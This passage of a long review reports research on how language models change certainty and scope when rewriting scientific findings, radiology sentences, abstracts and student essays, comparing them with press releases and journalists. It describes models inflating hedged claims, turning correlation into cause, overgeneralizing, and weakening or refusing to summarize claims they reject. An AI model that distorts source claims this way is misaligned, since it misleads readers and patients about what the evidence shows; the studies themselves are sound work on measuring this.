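Most of the models tested so far strengthen claims when they rewrite them, at least with scientific and medical sentences. The fullest evidence comes from Belem and colleagues, who asked five models to rewrite single sentences, using prompts that did not mention certainty. They then used their pairwise judge to count how often the rewrite sounded more or less certain than the source. All the sentences were in English and none came from chat users, so the rates may not hold for messages like the one about the father's headaches.

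### The texts and the tasks

The scientific material was 397 findings from published papers in fields such as biology, psychology and computer science, taken from SPICED, a collection that pairs findings with news reports about them. The medical material was 800 sentences from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital. An automatic scorer had labelled half of these sentences uncertain and half certain. X-ray reports are mostly plain description, so the sample has a far higher share of uncertain sentences than an ordinary report.

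The models either paraphrased each scientific finding or rewrote it as a *New York Times* journalist would. They also paraphrased each radiology sentence and rewrote it in plainer language. Three of the models are the cheaper, faster members of commercial families: GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The other two, Qwen3 (8B) and Llama 3.3 (70B), are free to download. The table gives the CD for each task, in percent.

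| Model | Scientific paraphrase | News rewrite | Radiology paraphrase | Radiology simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Every model changed certainty more often when it wrote news than when it paraphrased the same findings. The gap was 5 points for Llama and 27 for Claude.

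Every model also did better on radiology than on science, but the prompts may explain part of that difference. The prompt for scientific paraphrases, unlike the one for radiology paraphrases, told models to avoid copying phrases from the source, which pushes them to replace words such as "may" and "suggests". The simplification prompt told models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations.

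### What the changes look like

The scientific examples below come from Belem and colleagues' own tables.

| Source | Restatement | Model and task |
|---|---|---|
| "We show that this single meal had an overall and long-lasting impact." | "Our analysis proves that a single meal had a widespread and long-term impact." | Gemini, paraphrase |
| The happiness of having a child "may be strongest" the first time | It "is strongest" the first time | Gemini, paraphrase |
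| Vitamin D and circuit training "would have positive effects on abdominal fat" | They "significantly reduced abdominal fat" | Claude, paraphrase |
| Studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make amputation wounds regrow tissue | "Scientists have discovered" that they can | Claude, news |
| How water-repellent a channel's pore is "is correlated with" how the channel activates | It "directly dictates" how the channel opens and closes | Gemini, news |

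Models also strengthen claims in ways other than deleting "may". In the last example, a correlation becomes a cause. In the growth-factor example, "discovered" presupposes that the result is true, as "realized" does. Gemini and Qwen3 also wrote "Researchers have discovered" for that finding, while GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence that". When Belem and colleagues read the outputs, they noticed more generally that Claude and Gemini tended to adopt the phrasing of science journalism, while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the researchers' own voice and verbs.

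One model can also strengthen a claim that another weakens. One finding was that results "point to the remarkable efficacy" of a system for delivering a cancer drug, which the researchers had tested on tumours grown in chicken eggs. Gemini wrote that the system "is highly effective", but Claude wrote only that it "shows promise".

In radiology, small wording changes can affect what a reader thinks the scan shows. Qwen3's lung-disease paraphrase, described earlier, turned one possible explanation into the cause. Another radiologist's sentence said that the outline of the heart "appears top normal in size", meaning at the upper end of the normal range. The restatement was "The heart is a normal size." A third sentence described a cloudy area as "concerning for pneumonia", and a model changed this to "indicating a strong likelihood of pneumonia". The new version is still hedged, so a search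 for missing hedges could overlook the change, but the judge gave it the highest score for added certainty.

### Which direction is more common?

The next table separates increases from decreases, averaging the two tasks for each kind of text. The last two columns give the inflation-to-deflation ratios.

| Model | Science: stronger | Science: weaker | Radiology: stronger | Radiology: weaker | Science: ratio | Radiology: ratio |
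|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 19.0% | 21.9% | 14.4% | 4.8% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 24.2% | 16.0% | 8.6% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 42.9% | 24.8% | 15.5% | 10.1% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 33.4% | 17.0% | 16.1% | 8.6% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 33.5% | 33.1% | 12.3% | 19.9% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them, in both science and radiology text. GPT-5.4 nano strengthened and weakened science claims about equally often, but it strengthened three radiology sentences for every one it weakened. Llama was balanced on science and weakened radiology sentences more often than it strengthened them. Even the models that mostly strengthened claims also weakened many, so a reader cannot correct for the bias by assuming that every restatement is too strong.

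When Belem and colleagues excluded slight differences and counted only news rewrites that were "clearly" more or less certain, four of the five models still strengthened claims 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they weakened them.

The result also holds with a different evaluator. The retrained Wührl scorer tends to miss strengthening, so it should understate inflation, but it still found more strengthening than weakening in all five models' news rewrites and in four of the five models' scientific paraphrases.

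The scorer and the judge give different results for Llama, however. By the scorer's ratings, Llama strengthened the claims in 11.8 percent of its radiology paraphrases and weakened them in only 1.2 percent. On scientific text, it strengthened claims nearly twice as often as it weakened them. The scorer was trained on scientific findings and reports about them, so it may be less accurate on X-ray reports, but that would not explain the different results on scientific text. Llama may therefore appear balanced only because of how the judge rates its paraphrases.

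### Tentative and confident sources

Even a model with no bias would strengthen more claims than it weakened in a sample with many tentative sentences, because a sentence that sounds extremely doubtful can hardly become less certain (a floor effect). Similarly, a sentence that already sounds completely certain cannot become more certain (a ceiling effect).

To test whether this explains the results, Belem and colleagues ranked the source sentences by certainty. The judge compared each scientific finding with 25 others chosen at random, then with others close to it in the first ranking. A statistical model gave each sentence *i* a strength λᵢ that best fitted the outcomes, using the formula

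P(*i* judged more certain than *j*) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + θ√(λᵢλⱼ))

Here θ, which is at least 1, allows for ties. If two sentences are equally strong and θ is 1.5, each has a 40 percent chance of winning, and the chance of a tie is 20 percent.

The top quarter of the ranking became the high-certainty group and the bottom quarter the low-certainty group. One of the highest-ranked findings was that the activity of 456 genes had changed significantly in a tumour. One of the lowest-ranked was that models "suggest" farmland "may" help opossums spread.

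Limited room on the scale does not seem to fully explain the pattern, because it would lead models to strengthen tentative sentences about as often as they weakened confident ones. On science, every model except Llama strengthened 50 to 75 percent of the tentative findings but weakened only 10 to 35 percent of the confident ones. On radiology, every model except Llama strengthened 25 to 30 percent of the tentative findings and weakened under 16 percent of the confident ones.

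Tentative sentences may be easier to alter than confident ones, and this comparison doesn't account for that. "The right lung is clear" has no hedge to reword, so a paraphrase can easily keep its certainty. "This could potentially be projectional", meaning that a shadow may be an artefact of the X-ray angle, has two hedges, and replacing or dropping either can strengthen the claim. The results show that tentative sentences are at greater risk, but not that a model would tend to choose the stronger wording if both were equally easy to write.

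Hedges cannot fully explain the strengthening either, because Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the most confident scientific findings. One of these findings stated with confidence that three in four participants "perceived" that alcohol advertisements broke an industry rule. Claude wrote that they "identified" the advertisements as breaking it, which implies that the advertisements did break the rule.

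The user's message about headaches contains "I think" and "might", so it resembles the tentative group. If models rewrote chat messages the way they rewrite scientific findings, the average rates would understate the risk of making a message like this sound more certain.

### Does shortening explain it?

A model may accidentally drop hedges when it shortens a sentence. Belem and colleagues tested this with a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Shorter outputs were more likely to inflate certainty, but news rewriting still increased inflation after accounting for length, similarity in meaning and which model wrote the text.

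Even among outputs within one word of the source's length, several models strengthened about 45 to 55 percent of their news rewrites. Shortening contributes to inflation but therefore does not fully account for it. A writer can also raise certainty without cutting any words, for example by replacing "show" with "prove".

### Do human journalists change certainty as often?

The way journalists write doesn't seem to fully explain the models' news results. Belem and colleagues used the same judge to score news sentences that people had written about the same findings, and found a CD of 23.9 percent, compared with 44.3 to 75.3 percent for the five models.

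The journalists and the models were not doing the same task, though. The journalists may have read the whole paper, interviewed its authors or worked with an editor, and nobody had asked them to rewrite one isolated sentence. A controlled test would give people and models the same sentences and instructions. The human figure also depends on the measure. When Wührl and colleagues collected separate grades for findings and reports, the grades differed far more often.

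Belem and colleagues do not divide the 23.9 percent into increases and decreases, so it does not show that journalists exaggerate. The University of Michigan School of Information's *UMSI researchers find journalists temper (un)certainty in science communications* (2022) describes a large study in which journalists tended to tone scientific claims down.

### Larger models

Most of the five models in the main experiment were small, so Belem and colleagues also tested larger relatives of three of them. To save money, they tested these larger models only on news rewriting and radiology paraphrasing. The decreases below are the reported CD minus the reported increases.

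| Model | News: stronger | News: weaker | Radiology: stronger | Radiology: weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
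| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest CD on both tasks, at 39.5 percent on news and 11 percent on radiology. Its radiology rate is close to the judge's false-difference rate in the controlled test, so some or even most of it may be noise.

Larger Claude models changed certainty less often in news, with CD falling from 74.8 percent for Haiku to 55.7 percent for Opus, but Opus did little better than Haiku on radiology. The larger Claude models are also newer versions, so size may not explain the drop in news. Among the three GPT-5.4 models, which belong to one generation, the largest had the highest news CD.

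Whether models strengthen or weaken claims varies more than the overall conclusion about inflation suggests. GPT-5.4 weakened about twice as many news rewrites as it strengthened, and GPT-5.4 mini also leaned towards weakening. The retrained scorer showed the same tendency in GPT-5.4 mini but the opposite in the five models of the main experiment. On radiology, both GPT models strengthened far more sentences than they weakened, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 weakened more than it strengthened. A model's behaviour on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict its behaviour on another. The tests ran between March and May 2026, so later models may behave differently.

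### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

A restatement often becomes the source of the next one. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own paraphrase, for up to five rounds. The judge compared each new version with the original sentence.

On science, nearly all the change happened in the first round, but on radiology, inflation kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20 percent of the sentences after one round and 40 percent after five. The share of weakened sentences changed little, staying under 15 percent for every model except Llama.

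Two chains show how a hedge wears away:

- "There could be tiny pleural effusions", meaning fluid around the lungs, became "may be present" and later "are present".
- A cloudy area that "could represent an early pneumonia" led to "infiltrates are suggested by" and then "infiltration is evidenced by".

Each step is small enough to seem acceptable as a paraphrase of the sentence before it, so checking each version only against the previous one could miss how far the last has moved from the first. Radiology sentences that had become stronger rarely returned to their original certainty, while those that had become weaker were more likely to end up stronger later.

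The two kinds of text may have given different results because the radiology sentences had more hedges to lose. Belem and colleagues counted 4.84 hedges and similar markers per hundred words in the radiology sources and 1.54 in the scientific ones. But they had deliberately chosen many uncertain radiology sentences, and the two sets differ in many other ways.

Longer chains may also affect how readers judge a text. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes experiments in which AI systems passed a text along 100 times. People found the result more polished and credible than the original, even though it conveyed less factual information. This suggests that readers may not notice the lost information, though credibility is not the same as expressed certainty.

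Repeated rewriting does not always strengthen claims. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), an AI writer revised its own reports in response to criticism and used about 56 percent more hedges per thousand words. The writer was defending its own analysis rather than restating someone else's, so the result does not contradict the radiology chains. It does show that the effect of another round depends on the model's task.

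### Whole documents

People ask a model to rewrite a page more often than a sentence, so Belem and colleagues tested the five original models on 500 academic abstracts. They chose abstracts from 2020 because people had almost certainly written them without AI. The models rephrased each abstract at about the same length and summarized it in one sentence. They also paraphrased and simplified the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports.

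CD was much lower than for single sentences, at 15 to 25 percent of the claims in abstracts and 2 to 5 percent of the sentences in X-ray reports. But a larger share of the changes in abstracts were increases in certainty. GPT-5.4 nano made 3.1 times as many increases as decreases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 made 11.3 times as many. Belem and colleagues report a ratio of 12.3 for Llama, but their figures for increases and decreases give about 3.5. In X-ray reports, the ratios ranged from 0.9 for Llama to 4.6 for Claude.

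The lower rates are weak evidence that models handle documents more carefully. An unusually large share of the radiology sentences in the earlier experiment expressed doubt, whereas a full report contains many plain statements that are hard to distort. The prompt for rephrasing abstracts also told models to preserve the academic tone, which may have helped keep the hedges. Researchers have also tested the judge less thoroughly on documents.

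A low rate per sentence can still affect many documents. The X-ray reports used in the sentence experiment averaged about six sentences. At Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of 3.4 percent, about one sentence in every five reports would have altered certainty.

A separate experiment also suggests that the task matters. In *The Slop Paradox*, Ansari (2026) had a language model rewrite 450 chest X-ray reports as record summaries, standardized reports and teaching cases, then measured the loss of medical terms, the loss of uncertain language and how well the text still matched the X-ray image. The damage depended more on the type of rewriting than on the medical content.

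### Claims that a model rejects

The experiments so far used genuine findings and reports. Models may behave differently when a source's claim conflicts with what they have learned. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except for the central claim, which the model accepted in one version and rejected in the other. Both versions presented their claim as the conclusion of a large study. The researchers asked 22 model versions from eight families to summarize the documents.

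Every model was less faithful to the claims it rejected, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points when the prompt just asked for a summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and reported only about two-thirds of the rejected claims faithfully. Some summaries weakened a claim by changing "confirmed" to "alleges" or calling the claim "debunked". On misinformation and social bias, Sonnet refused to summarize almost half of the rejected claims, and one version of the open model Tulu-3 reported the opposite of the source in almost half of its summaries.

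Sonnet was faithful to about 99 percent of the claims it accepted, but the documents stated their claims firmly, so a summary had little doubt to remove. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with Sonnet's 66.8 percent CD in news rewriting. Zahraei and colleagues also had a category for summaries that weakened a claim but none for those that strengthened it. Their results show that a model can weaken, refuse or reverse a claim it rejects, but not how often it would strengthen a tentative claim it accepts.

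## Do summaries overstate research, and do people do the same?

A research finding usually reaches the public through a chain of people. Scientists write a paper, a press officer turns it into a press release, a journalist writes a story, and a reader tells a friend. Each of these people, like a model, can make the finding sound stronger, weaker or broader. Most of the evidence on people and models concerns published health research, and none of it concerns messages people send to an assistant.

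### Press releases and news stories

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. They compared each press release and story with its paper in three respects:

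- **Advice.** Coders gave each text one of four levels: no advice, implicit advice, explicit advice to someone other than the reader (such as doctors), or explicit advice to the reader.
- **Causal claims.** If a study had only observed that two things occurred together, coders placed its main claim on a seven-level scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks below "might increase" and "can increase", and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" is at the top.
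- **Conclusions about humans.** If a study used animals, cells or a simulation, coders noted whether the text presented the finding as one about people.

A press release or story counted as exaggerated if its level was higher than the paper's. Two later studies used nearly the same method. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 press releases from journals such as *The Lancet* and *Nature*. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) returned to the universities and examined 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015.

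| Press releases | Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated when the press release did | Stories that exaggerated when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| | Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| | Conclusions about humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% |
| | Causal claims | 21% | 80% | 26% |
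| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| | Causal claims | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| | Conclusions about humans | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The pattern for causal claims was similar each time. About 81 percent of stories exaggerated the causal claim when the press release had done so, compared with 18 percent when it had not. The researchers express this gap as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 81 percent gives odds of about 4.3 and 18 percent gives odds of about 0.22. Dividing 4.3 by 0.22 gives an odds ratio of about 20. Stories were about four and a half times as likely to exaggerate when the press release had, not 20 times, because 81 percent is four and a half times 18 percent.

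The link for advice disappeared in the 2014–15 press releases, and Bratton and colleagues think this was partly because of how the coders classified advice. Suppose a paper links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, and a journalist adds that readers should still not eat too much of it. The coders had to count this sensible warning as exaggerated advice because it was not in the paper.

Exaggerated conclusions about humans became less common, probably because British institutions agreed in 2014 to mention animals in press releases about animal research. Researchers and press officers had told the team that some press releases left out the animals to avoid identifying the laboratories. People can therefore overstate a finding without wanting to make it more impressive.

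Readers may also see no difference between some steps on the causal scale. Bratton and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers did not consistently distinguish "associated with", "linked to" and "might increase". Treating these phrases as equal lowered the exaggeration rates for 2011, but exaggerated stories still tended to follow exaggerated press releases.

Journalists also passed on caveats from press releases. Only about one in seven press releases in the combined 2011 data contained a caveat, such as a warning that the study could not establish a cause. But the odds that a story included a caveat about a causal claim were 9.5 times higher when the press release had one. Sumner and colleagues found no sign that caveats made newspapers less likely to cover the research.

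### Do press releases cause the exaggeration?

These studies are correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. Some findings may be easy to exaggerate, so a press officer and a journalist could independently overstate the same paper in the same way. Journalists are known to rely heavily on press releases, so copying is a likely explanation, but the correlation cannot prove it.

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested the explanation with a randomized trial. Nine British press offices sent them 312 press releases on health research just before publication. The researchers randomly assigned each one to receive one of two kinds of suggestion, both or neither:

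- **Reworded claims.** The headline and main claim should match the evidence, with "may" or "is associated with" for a correlation and a direct causal claim for an experiment.
- **An added statement.** A sentence should explain whether the study could establish a cause.

Press releases in the control group received only a trivial change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse any suggestion.

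The suggestions had little effect on the news. Headlines matched the evidence in 56 percent of stories when the researchers had suggested rewording the press release, and in 52 percent when they had not. For the main claims, the figures were 62 and 60 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This was a weak test because press offices were already writing more carefully. Among press releases about observational studies, the main claim was cautious in 91 percent of those that received a suggested rewording, but also in 82 percent of those that didn't. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) also reports an improvement after the first study appeared.

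Adams and colleagues then ignored the random groups, compared the press releases as published, and this time found a large gap. News headlines matched the evidence in 60 percent of cases when the press release's headline did, and in 32 percent when it did not. But this comparison is correlational, so it has the same weakness as the earlier studies. The trial supports a small causal effect on headlines but does not show how much larger the true effect might be.

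### Changes in both directions

People sometimes weaken findings when they report them, which a count of exaggerations misses. Wührl and colleagues graded pairs of findings and reports, and the report sounded more certain than the paper in 33 percent of them. Certainty changed in 60 percent of pairs, so the report must have sounded less certain in about 27 percent.

That gives an inflation-to-deflation ratio of about 1.2. Three of the five models that Belem and colleagues tested on science had ratios between 1.5 and 2. The comparison is rough because the two teams measured certainty differently, but it suggests that people strengthen and weaken findings more equally than those models do.

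People's changes to scope were more one-sided. News reports were more general than the paper in 42.5 percent of pairs and more specific in 28.5 percent. For tweets, the figures were 67.4 and 16.5 percent. Annotators often disagreed about which version was more general (κ was about 0.2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But random disagreement alone would produce errors in both directions, so it can't easily explain the lopsided result for tweets.

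Scope and certainty can also change in opposite directions. In one of their examples, a paper reported with confidence that adolescents whose fathers talked to them about weight were more likely to diet and to control their weight in unhealthy ways. The news version said that parents who talk to their kids about weight could cause eating disorders. It extended the finding from fathers to all parents and turned a correlation into a cause, but the word "could" made it less certain than the paper.

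### Papers that already overstate their results

All these comparisons use the paper as the baseline, and papers can overstate their own results. In *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024) reviewed prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time, from four top medical journals. About half the studies generalized beyond the population studied. The reviewers found no evidence that these papers had larger or more nationally diverse samples to justify the broader claims.

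Researchers may overgeneralize without meaning to. In *Generalization bias in science*, Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022) propose that people generalize automatically, so scientists have to make an effort to hold back. They argue against the usual view that scientists first assess how far their data apply and then draw a conclusion. They draw on findings from across the cognitive sciences, and their proposal would explain why careful scientists overgeneralize even when they gain nothing by it.

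Checking a claim against the evidence in its own paper is harder than comparing two sentences. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, trained a model to do this using more than 10,000 claims from machine-learning papers at two leading conferences. Their system retrieves relevant evidence from the body of the paper, then scores how far the claim goes beyond it. They calibrated the scores using the papers' peer-review comments.

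The strength of a claim can also vary within a paper. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS 120B read papers from eight journals and rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly the main result was claimed in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. In six of the journals, in subjects such as agronomy, electronics and healthcare, the claim was weakest on average in the discussion. In the humanities and social science journals, it was about equally strong in all three parts.

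This matters for summaries because a model may have access only to the abstract of a paywalled paper. Its summary could match the abstract's certainty exactly and still sound more certain than the scientists do in their discussion section.

Thelwall's model also rated claims weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the more mathematical journals. Most papers in most fields contained hedges, but hedges were less common in the electronics journal and in a journal on fractals, perhaps because a mathematical proof leaves little room for doubt. Thelwall used one model and papers from one publisher, and did not check the ratings against human readers because the aim was to learn how a model would interpret the papers.

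### Do people repeat hedged remarks?

Liu and Fox Tree (2012), in *Hedges enhance memory but inhibit retelling*, studied how listeners recalled precise quantities from spontaneous speech. Listeners were less likely to mention a quantity when retelling a conversation if the speaker had hedged it. The word "like" did not have this effect, although people often treat it as a sign of vagueness. Listeners would therefore be more likely to repeat "he had, like, two headaches" than "he had about two headaches".

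When the listeners answered questions about what they had heard, hedges improved their memory, so they had not simply forgotten the hedged quantities. Perhaps people prefer not to pass on details they know to be shaky.

Leaving out a doubtful detail is different from dropping its hedge. If a friend retells the headache message without mentioning the pills, nobody will conclude from it that the pills are to blame. A model that writes "the new pills are giving him headaches" keeps the detail but removes the doubt. Still, omitting the doubtful parts can make the whole account sound more certain than it was.

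### How often do models overgeneralize?

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether models broaden scientific conclusions when they summarize them. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Developers have since replaced all ten models.

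The researchers coded a conclusion as general if it used a generic, the present tense or a recommendation. A summary overgeneralized if it had a general conclusion and the original did not. These examples come from their paper:

| Shift | Original abstract | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| From particular patients to a generic | Among patients having a hip or knee replaced, aspirin "resulted in a significantly higher rate" of blood clots than enoxaparin | Enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after such operations (LLaMA 3.3) |
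| From past to present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats | It "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5) |
| From description to recommendation | The findings "have immediate implications for government communicators" | "Government communicators should consider" more formal designs (Claude 2) |

The scheme measures scope, not certainty, and Peters and Chin-Yee found hedges in many of the overgeneralized summaries. For example, LLaMA's full sentence about enoxaparin includes "the study suggests".

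Coders can apply the scheme consistently because it depends mostly on grammar. A third researcher coded 100 texts without knowing which came from models, and agreed closely with the other two (κ between 0.79 and 0.95).

The main rates come from 100 medical abstracts, 80 with a restricted conclusion and 20 with a general one. This table shows how six of the newer models in the study changed those conclusions when the prompt simply asked for a summary.

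| Model | Restricted conclusions made general (of 80) | General conclusions made restricted (of 20) | Net increase in general conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 2 | 69 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 3 | 45 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 3 | 26 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | 5 | 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 2 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 11 |

Peters and Chin-Yee's best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26 to 73 percent of cases. This range is the net increase across three prompts, after subtracting the summaries that narrowed a conclusion. The rates varied with the prompt and, in some tests, with the software's randomness setting.

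The raw counts make some models look more one-sided than they were, because 80 abstracts had restricted conclusions that could be broadened and only 20 had general ones that could be narrowed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 of the 80, or 18 percent, and narrowed 3 of the 20, or 15 percent, which is close to balanced. LLaMA 3.3 was biased toward broadening, since it broadened 89 percent of the restricted conclusions and narrowed 10 percent of the general ones.

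Claude models overgeneralized least, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. In the full set of 200 abstracts, the older Claude 2 narrowed 13 conclusions and broadened 10.

The three shifts also differed in frequency. With the same simple request, four older models each added a recommendation to between three and six of the 200 abstracts and removed one from between four and ten, so they dropped advice slightly more often than they added it. Their most common change was to turn a statement about particular people or a stated quantity into a generic statement.

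Newer models tended to overgeneralize more than older ones, but not always. On the medical abstracts, the net increase rose from 31 for LLaMA 2 to 69 for LLaMA 3.3. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 30 for GPT-4 Turbo to 45 for ChatGPT-4o, then fell to 21 for ChatGPT-4.5. This pattern is too irregular to predict how current models behave. Belem and colleagues tested 2026 models on academic abstracts, but they measured certainty rather than scope, so their results do not show whether overgeneralization has become more or less common.

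### Comparison with expert summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people. For each of the 100 full medical articles, they found the summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts describe new studies for other doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a general conclusion, but the models' summaries were. The odds of containing one were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'.

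This result is a ratio of odds, though people often describe it as models being nearly five times as likely to overgeneralize. If 30 percent of the expert summaries had contained general conclusions, the same ratio would put the models at about 68 percent, a little over twice the experts' share. The average also combines very different models, with odds about twice as high as the experts' for GPT-4 Turbo and about 29 times as high for DeepSeek.

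The result depends on which people the models are compared with. Journal Watch authors know the field and write for readers who would notice a careless claim. University press officers write for journalists, and a third of their 2011 press releases on correlational research made exaggerated causal claims. None of these studies gave a press officer and a model the same paper and instructions, so they cannot show which would overstate the findings more.

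### Can a generic be a fair summary?

Counting every generic as an error would be too strict. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that scientists need general statements, and that readers may reasonably want to know what a finding means for people today, not only for the patients in a trial. Generics also make complex results easier to follow. "Statins reduce heart attacks" may be a good answer to a question about statins, because it can draw on many trials.

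A summary of one study should report what that study found. One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, given once a week at either of two doses, improved blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes but did not affect their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. That description omits the trial's length, the doses tested and the lack of effect on body mass index. Even if later research supported the broader claim, the summary would still misreport this trial.

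Another defence is that readers supply the missing limits themselves. Scientists know that a finding comes from particular people under particular conditions, so perhaps they read "statins reduce heart attacks" as if it were hedged. If so, they should judge the generic claim to be about as broad as a more careful version of it.

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested this with 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each participant read 18 research conclusions, of which a third were generics, a third were in the past tense and a third had hedges such as "might" or "the study suggests". They used a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people, to rate how widely each conclusion applied.

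Psychologists rated generics about 0.3 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers about 0.5 points lower. Psychologists also lowered their ratings more than laypeople did when a claim was hedged or in the past tense. For biomedical researchers, this larger drop was clear only for the past tense. These drops suggest that the experts did not treat generics as already hedged. Peters and colleagues conclude that experts recognize a generic as a broad claim and are more sceptical of it.

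That conclusion is stronger for psychologists than for biomedical researchers, and some people may have rated how broad a sentence sounded rather than how widely they believed it applied. Either way, the gap between experts and laypeople matters because a scientist can write a generic statement that colleagues read cautiously and the public reads as a claim about nearly everyone.

The survey also included two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which rated generics as even broader than laypeople did. This may be one reason models use them so readily. DeepSeek's explanations of its ratings often cited other research on the topic, and Peters and colleagues allow that a model's wide knowledge could sometimes justify a high rating. But they argue that even a well-supported generic hides differences between people, and that the published literature is skewed because studies that find no effect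 often go unpublished.

Participants also chose the best wording for a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. Among those who made a choice, 64 percent preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and 6 percent chose the generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment". Some participants thought the generic sounded overconfident. ChatGPT-5's answer was the generic in 26 of 50 trials, and its stated reason was that hedging with "might" or attributing the claim to the study can "dilute the message".

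The survey also gives reason to doubt how Peters and Chin-Yee count a change of tense, because laypeople rated past-tense conclusions as only somewhat less general than generics. If a model changes "did not result in" to "does not increase", an expert may notice a broader claim, but many other readers would have read the original almost as broadly.

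## What happens to users' own hedges when an assistant edits or writes up their words?

When models edit essays, write up appointments or summarize meetings, they sometimes remove people's hedges, sometimes keep or add them, and sometimes leave out the whole hedged remark. These tasks are closer to ordinary use than paraphrasing scientific findings, because the words belong to someone who will use the result or appear in it. But most of the researchers who studied these tasks measured something other than certainty, such as opinions, word counts or missing attributions, so their results do not give a rate of certainty inflation for users' own words.

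### Edited essays

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used essays for or against self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student revised a first draft after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku and asked for five kinds of edit (general revision, minimal edits, grammar corrections, completion and expansion). They then compared the results with the students' own revisions.

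The models changed the essays more than the students did, even when the prompt asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections. In one grammar correction, Claude Haiku changed a student's closing argument in three ways:

| | Student's draft | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" |
| Conclusion | "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready" |
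| Added condition | None | "until we can implement them efficiently" |

Dropping "perhaps" turns a tentative conclusion into a definite one. The new condition limits it a little by implying that America could become ready. The most serious error is in the reason, which now supports the opposite conclusion.

The experts' comments may have contributed to such changes. They covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so even a model told to correct only the grammar also had advice about the content.

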